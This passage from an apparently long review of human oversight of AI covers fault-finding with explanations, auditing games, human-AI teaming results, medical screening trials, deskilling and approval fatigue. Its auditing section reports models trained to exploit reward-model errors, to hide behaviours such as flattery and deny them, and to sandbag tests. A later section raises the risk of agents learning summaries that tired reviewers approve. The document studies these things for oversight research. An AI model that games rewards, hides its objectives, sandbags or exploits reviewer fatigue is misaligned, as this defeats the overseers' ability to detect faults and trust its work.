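The first four problems were planted in the data. Participants found them only 11 times of a possible 44, although each question named the right feature and any sign of doubt counted as success. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

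Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they did not voice suspicions more often or rate it as less ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards using the model.

The additive model's users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did, and the scrambled charts made them more sceptical. Some of the researchers developed the additive-model software, so they had a stake in this comparison, though not in the generally poor results. Neither part of the study included people working without charts, who might have found even fewer problems.

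A newer study, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), suggests that experience doesn't solve this. In it, 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP to explore records of the *Titanic*'s passengers. On ten questions about the data and model, the novices averaged 81 percent and the experts 74 percent, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. The novices studied the charts closely and tended to believe them. The experts skimmed them, and several who noticed signs of a problem in the data or model blamed SHAP. Only two correctly distinguished the tool from the faults it showed. But the experts were all 30 or younger, and a test of AI knowledge largely determined who counted as one.

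### Misleading clues in photographs

Explanations did help people find a fault in one well-known experiment. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a model trained to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of the model's predictions, including two mistakes. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 suggested that it might be relying on snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

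The snow was visible in the photographs and easy to recognise once an explanation highlighted it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when people don't know which clue to look for. They planted clues such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the clue to other images made it predict that class more than 85 percent of the time.

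In their experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged models that identified dog breeds. The researchers warned some of them about possible misleading clues and gave the others no warning. Participants then said whether they would recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
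|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty models, but without a warning no group clearly rejected them. With a warning, only people who were shown the importance of named concepts clearly rejected them. That method measures how much a model relies on a concept chosen in advance, such as "striped pattern", so someone must suspect a problem before the method can confirm it.

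Adebayo and colleagues also compared explanations of medical images by computer. When they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays, the highlighting methods pointed to the tag in models that relied on it, but often also in models that ignored it. A physician who trusted such a picture could remove something harmless. None of the highlighting methods reliably exposed the blurred background. The study covered only images, and columns in a hospital's table might be easier to check.

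*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown clues after all, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on whether they do. The score can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but people may still overlook it.

### Noticing a biased model

Recent studies of unfair models have produced conflicting results. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people who better understood charts of a biased model trusted it less, largely because they perceived more bias. Supporters of transparency would hope for this result. But it is a correlation, and people who were already suspicious may have studied the charts more carefully.

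Additional information can also reassure people when it shouldn't. *“Trust Junk” Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) compared three versions of an explanation, shown to groups of 28, 27 and 28 people. One was basic, another added statistics about the model's accuracy, and the last had the most padding. As the title indicates, the added material led people to support the model when they shouldn't have. The hospital model's excellent test score could have the same effect on a physician about to read its curves.

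Some people don't read explanations at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its data contradicted its initial assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail. An experiment may therefore find no benefit from explanations because few participants read them.

Explanations that address the fault directly may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer in simulated parole cases. The researchers knew exactly what the bias was because they had invented both the AI's recommendations and the explanations, whereas a hospital that knew this much about its own model would probably have fixed it already.

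### Searching for a hidden objective

Large language models have no short list of features to read, so researchers test inspection with *auditing games*, in which one team secretly trains a model to have a fault and others try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even by exploiting mistakes in the grading. For example, the model had learned from its training documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

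Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it.

This game is the best evidence that seeing inside a language model helps people find a fault in it, but it involved only four teams. The successful teams had both the internals and the training data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The team that failed may also have been less skilled or less lucky. All four teams knew there was a fault to find, whereas a hospital physician may assume that a model with an excellent score is sound.

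Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*, with an AI investigator in place of people. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to confess to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

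With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without using the model's internals. It used another model to write many varied pieces of text, which the suspect model then continued outside its usual chat format. Tools that used the internals helped with some of the easier models, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but sparse autoencoders helped little. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered overall success to 22.3 percent.

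These results conflict less with those of the human teams than they appear to. The successful teams could search the training data, but the investigator had no tool for doing so. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, and it sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that it underused some tools, had trouble telling signal from noise, and did not always turn clues into a hypothesis. The data scientists who saw the spike at age 38 and moved on had a similar problem.

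Talking with a model may not be enough to find other faults. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) describes a game used to test ten ways to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was insufficient in that game.

### Prior knowledge, expertise and tools

The experiments suggest that seeing inside helps people who are looking for a fault and have some idea of what it would look like. They don't support the broader assumption that people who can see a fault will notice it.

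Knowing what to look for made the clearest difference. A warning about odd apartments removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula, and only people with a warning rejected the faulty dog-breed models. But most of the data scientists needed to know both which column had a fault and what the fault would look like. The gorilla experiment is weak evidence that people may miss other faults when they have a narrow question to answer. The physician could therefore work from a list of common faults, such as mixed units and information recorded too late, and set aside time to explore without a question to answer.

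Expertise helped less consistently. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, more experienced data scientists were less easily misled by the scrambled charts, but the experts in the study by Naqvi and colleagues had no clear advantage, and most of the radiologists missed the gorilla. None of these experiments tested the medical knowledge needed to recognise the asthma pattern as dangerous.

The tool mattered too, but more information did not always help. People read an additive model's curves more accurately than SHAP charts, but the apartment formula's weights distracted the people who saw them. The tools are hard to rank further because each study used different people, faults and time limits.

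### Comparing control points directly

A fair comparison would give everyone the same planted faults and the same amount of time. Researchers could use the invented hospital data with its five faults and randomly assign each person to plot the data, read its documentation, study feature rankings, read an additive model's curves or run tests on the model. Each person would have four hours, including time to prepare any charts or tests, and would then list the faults they had found.

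Each fault should appear in a random half of the copies so that the researchers can count false alarms. If 60 percent of a group report a leaking ward code when it is there, but 50 percent report one when it isn't, the group has learned very little. The researchers should report results for each fault separately, because a feature ranking would probably expose the ward code easily and reveal nothing about deaths at home.

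Half of each group could get a list of common faults, to measure how much it helps to know what to look for. Each group could also include physicians and data scientists, to measure how much each kind of expertise helps.

The experiment would need many people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 50 percent in how often people find a particular fault, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number who see that fault in each group must be about:

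(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 − 0.25)² ≈ 55

Each fault appears in only half the copies, so each group would need about 110 people. Five groups would take 550 people and 2,200 hours, and reliably comparing physicians with data scientists would take more.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that such studies are difficult because people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, their skill varies, and there are too few experts. Each person could instead examine several datasets with different faults, using a different control point for each. This would require fewer people and allow for differences in skill. AI investigators could try the exercise first, as often as necessary, to identify faults that are too easy or too hard to find. Their results could not replace the human ones, because a tool that helps an AI investigator may not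 help a physician.

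## Whether human control improves results

Finding a fault helps patients only if someone then makes a good decision about it. Ward doctors could overrule the hospital group's model, and the physician could rebuild it, but either action might make the results worse. Control can also make people more willing to use a system, and many experiments measure only that willingness.

### Letting people adjust a forecast

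People often avoid a model once they know it makes mistakes, even when their own judgment is worse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether a little control would change this. They paid 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model, and they knew its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Thirty-two percent chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76 percent chose to use it when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

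The size of the permitted change hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47 percent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71 percent when they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when the limit was 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely improve a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so people seem to have wanted even a small say in the result.

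People who could adjust the model made smaller errors overall, but only because more of them used it. A third experiment randomly assigned 818 people to use the model unchanged, adjust it slightly or adjust it freely. Those who adjusted it freely made larger errors than those who used it unchanged, and slight adjustments made no clear difference.

Being able to adjust the model also made people trust it more. In the next round, 30 percent of those who had been free to adjust it chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. The second group had never made forecasts of their own, which may explain part of the difference. The model was the same for everyone, so the extra trust did not come from any improvement in it.

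In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 280 people forecasting hourly bicycle rentals, and showed about half of them the curves of an additive model. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who used it from 51.1 to 73.9 percent. Seeing the curves made no significant difference to that share (63.9 percent against 60.2). People who could adjust freely were wrong by 100 bicycles on average, compared with 128 for those who had to use the model unchanged or not at all, but the model's own average error was about 80. Sixty-eight participants beat the model, 67 of whom had access to its forecasts, though some may have been lucky over only 20 forecasts.

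Letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations can make them more willing to use it but less accurate in their decisions. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that the option to adjust recommendations made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm over an equally accurate human adviser. The option also made their decisions less accurate, and they intervened less often when the recommendations were worst.

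All these experiments gave people *outcome control*, the power to change what a model recommends. *Process control* is the power to decide how the model is built. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared the two in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing its inputs did not, and having both kinds of control worked no better than having one. Cheng and Chouldechova also had some trouble reproducing the earlier findings on outcome control. If the hospital group let its doctors choose the training algorithm, the doctors might accept the model more readily whether or not they had chosen well.

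### People, AI and both together

To learn whether human control improves results, researchers have to compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The combination shows *augmentation* if it does better than people alone, and *synergy* if it does better than both people alone and AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments used different scores, they converted each result to a common scale:

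*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The effect size *g* includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. A *g* of 0.5 means the combination did better by half a standard deviation.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
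| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but using the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would have worked better still. The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although results were significantly better for creative tasks than for decisions.

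In one set of experiments, combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but not when they were worse. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI again 73 percent, and the combination 90 percent. People made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, and the researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to ignore the AI. If so, the tasks on which combinations do best will become rarer as AI improves.

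The same researchers have since had AI agents repeat the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and reports a similar pattern: combining people and AI had an effect of +0.53 compared with people alone, and −0.35 compared with the better of people or AI alone. Few of the studies tested AI alone, so the second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but that finding is exploratory, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the agents' work.

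"The better of the two" is a demanding standard because an organisation has to know in advance which is better. The scores also depend on recorded outcomes, which can make a good decision look like a mistake. This can happen when a doctor overrules the hospital model to send an asthmatic patient to intensive care.

### Counting good and bad advice

An average score can't show *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by having people answer once alone and again after seeing the AI's suggestion.

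Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, did this with 108 people, who each answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes:

| AI's advice | First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,131 | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | 200 | 281 |
| Wrong | Right | 109 | 94 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | 264 |

The simplest measure of over-reliance is how often people end up wrong after wrong advice. Here that is 358 of 486 cases, or 74 percent. But in 264 of those cases people were wrong before the AI said anything, so the advice may have changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two newer measures that leave such cases out:

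- *Relative AI reliance*: of the times people were wrong and the advice was right, how often they switched to the right answer. Here it is 200 ÷ 481 = 42 percent.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the times people were right and the advice was wrong, how often they kept the right answer. Here it is 109 ÷ 203 = 54 percent.

People abandoned nearly half of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, and fixed fewer than half of their incorrect answers when it was right.

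The table also shows augmentation without synergy. People were right 64.6 percent of the time alone and 67.5 percent with advice, but the AI was right 77.5 percent of the time. The difference between the combination and the AI comes entirely from the cases where people departed from its advice:

(wrong advice that people corrected − right advice that they rejected) ÷ all cases = (128 − 343) ÷ 2,160 = −10 percentage points

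More generally, if the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and people correct a share *c* of its errors but reject a share *s* of its right answers, they improve its accuracy only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

Suppose the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time and doctors catch 60 percent of its errors. If they also reject more than about 3 percent of its right answers, the AI would do better alone. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital that considers a missed death 9 times as bad as an unnecessary admission could accept many more mistaken overrides if they only led to unnecessary admissions.

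Most studies of reliance on AI test people with no special knowledge of the task. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Methods that made people think before accepting advice tended to help. Showing people which features mattered, or how uncertain the AI was, had no clear effect.

### Doctors with wrong advice, and AI in screening

Bad AI advice can mislead even trained doctors. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with suggestions from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI. Doctors who got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 percent, while those who got suggestions without errors scored 85 percent. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the good advice that the first group didn't get in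 those three cases.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before forming their own opinion.

Breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence that people and AI can work well together. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Kristina Lång's team randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores. In results published in 2025, screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

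Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. The team therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often dangerous. In results published in 2026, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This showed that screening with AI was no worse by the trial's criterion, but the difference could be due to chance.

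A German study published in 2025 followed 463,094 women in ordinary screening. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for tests. If a radiologist marked a scan as normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a warning appeared, and these warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully correct for.

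Both programmes gave the software a particular job instead of having a doctor approve every answer. But neither had a group in which AI read the scans alone, so they can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's results.

### People who build systems

Nearly all these studies are about people using a finished system. Much less is known about whether people who help build a system improve it.

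Human corrections have sometimes improved results. Crowd workers improved the text classifier in the LIME paper by choosing words to delete, and changing the label removed most of the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues had found. These cases show that a good correction can work, but not how often people would make one given the chance.

People may be better at avoiding bad models than at finding the best. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that managers who choose a forecasting model don't always pick the most accurate one, but are often good at rejecting the worst. Having a choice can also make them more satisfied and less inclined to change the forecasts later. The ability to reject bad models would suit the hospital group, since the physician's main task is to keep a dangerous model out of use.

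People can also disagree about which model is best. Participants in *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) chose among models with different trade-offs between overall errors and differences between groups. The smallest difference between groups was the choice of 21.8 percent, and 16.8 percent chose the fewest errors. Seeing the options changed how much 47.4 percent of participants trusted the algorithm. Of those, about half trusted it more and the rest trusted it less.

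Builders' impressions are a poor guide to whether an arrangement works. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which software developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks with AI but believed it had made them at least 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but developers could still misjudge their effect.

### Skills that fade

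People who make good decisions at first may not keep doing so. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including emergencies. But operators who rarely do the work lose the skill and awareness of what is going on that they need in an emergency. Bainbridge also pointed out that even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a display where little happens.

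A study of colonoscopies suggests that this can happen to doctors. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four centres in Poland that had introduced AI software to highlight adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months afterwards, they used the software for only some patients, and found at least one adenoma in 22.4 percent of those examined without it.

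A real loss of skill on that scale within months would be alarming, because the doctors were experienced. But the study compared different patients at different times and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have become less attentive without losing skill, which would require a different remedy.

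People who are still learning may never acquire the skill. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic, programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who wrote the code by hand. A data scientist who learns the job by approving an agent's work might therefore find it harder to spot the agent's mistakes.

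### Approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. An agent takes many steps and produces plans, code and explanations faster than anyone can read them. It also repeatedly asks for permission to continue, and people who get many requests stop reading them closely, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Meanwhile, they get less practice at the work itself. According to the paper, overseeing agents therefore makes people worse at oversight.

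The AI could then get worse too. If developers treat each approval as a sign of good work and train on it, an agent may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk rather than something they have observed.

They propose remedies for developers and for the organisations that use agents. The hospital group could apply some of them like this:

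| Remedy | Use in the hospital group |
|---|---|
| Commit first | Doctors record their own estimate of a patient's risk before they see the model's |
| Limit what needs approval | An agent may draw charts freely but must ask before it changes a label |
| Review in batches | The physician sees all the changes to the temperature column together |
| Plant known errors | Some outputs contain deliberate mistakes, to test whether reviewers catch them |
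| Practise unaided | Doctors regularly assess patients without the model |
| Separate the roles | Whoever approves the model gains nothing from its release |

Planted errors help show whether a high approval rate means that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking. If a physician catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, though with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. In a hospital, someone would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient.

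The first remedy has the best support because it fits the results of Agudo and colleagues and the methods that helped in the review by Raees and Papangelis. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the remedies together, and they acknowledge some drawbacks. People may dislike systems that slow them down, and an employer could use records of how carefully staff review an agent's work to judge their performance.

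One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must answer for. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help but say a tired reviewer may not read them. A third objection is that well-trained AI will need no oversight. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on people's approval can't guarantee it if those people have stopped checking.

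The argument that agents wear down their overseers relies heavily on studies of other kinds of AI and on users' own accounts. It is a good reason to measure reviewers' performance over months. So far there is little evidence of how quickly reviewers get worse, or whether a break or practice would restore their skill.

### Charts that encourage doubt

Much research on visualising AI has aimed to increase trust. Marai and colleagues argue that many people now trust AI too much, and that charts should also support "healthy skepticism". They describe clinicians who trusted a treatment model unconditionally, even when its developers knew the predictions were wrong.

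The model's interface used a gallery of similar patients to show how the model reached its predictions. People who had helped build the system liked the gallery, but wider audiences did not use it. Marai and colleagues conclude that someone who already trusts a system won't explore an interactive explanation of it. Warnings should therefore be visible without a click, and designers should show a model's failures, the limits of its data and any decline in its accuracy over time.

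One of their designs puts a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside each recommendation to show how much data supports it. It also shows a second prediction, based on the most similar patients, to make the clinician stop and think. The researchers draw on their own experience and present the proposal as a research agenda. They did not test whether such designs improve decisions.

Bohlen and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from their experiment, in which static curves had no significant effect. They suggest interactive explanations that let people change the inputs and see how the prediction changes. These might suit the physician, who has set aside hours to examine the model. A ward doctor with a few minutes for each patient would probably get more from a note beside an asthmatic patient's predicted risk, saying that nearly all similar patients in the records had gone to intensive care.
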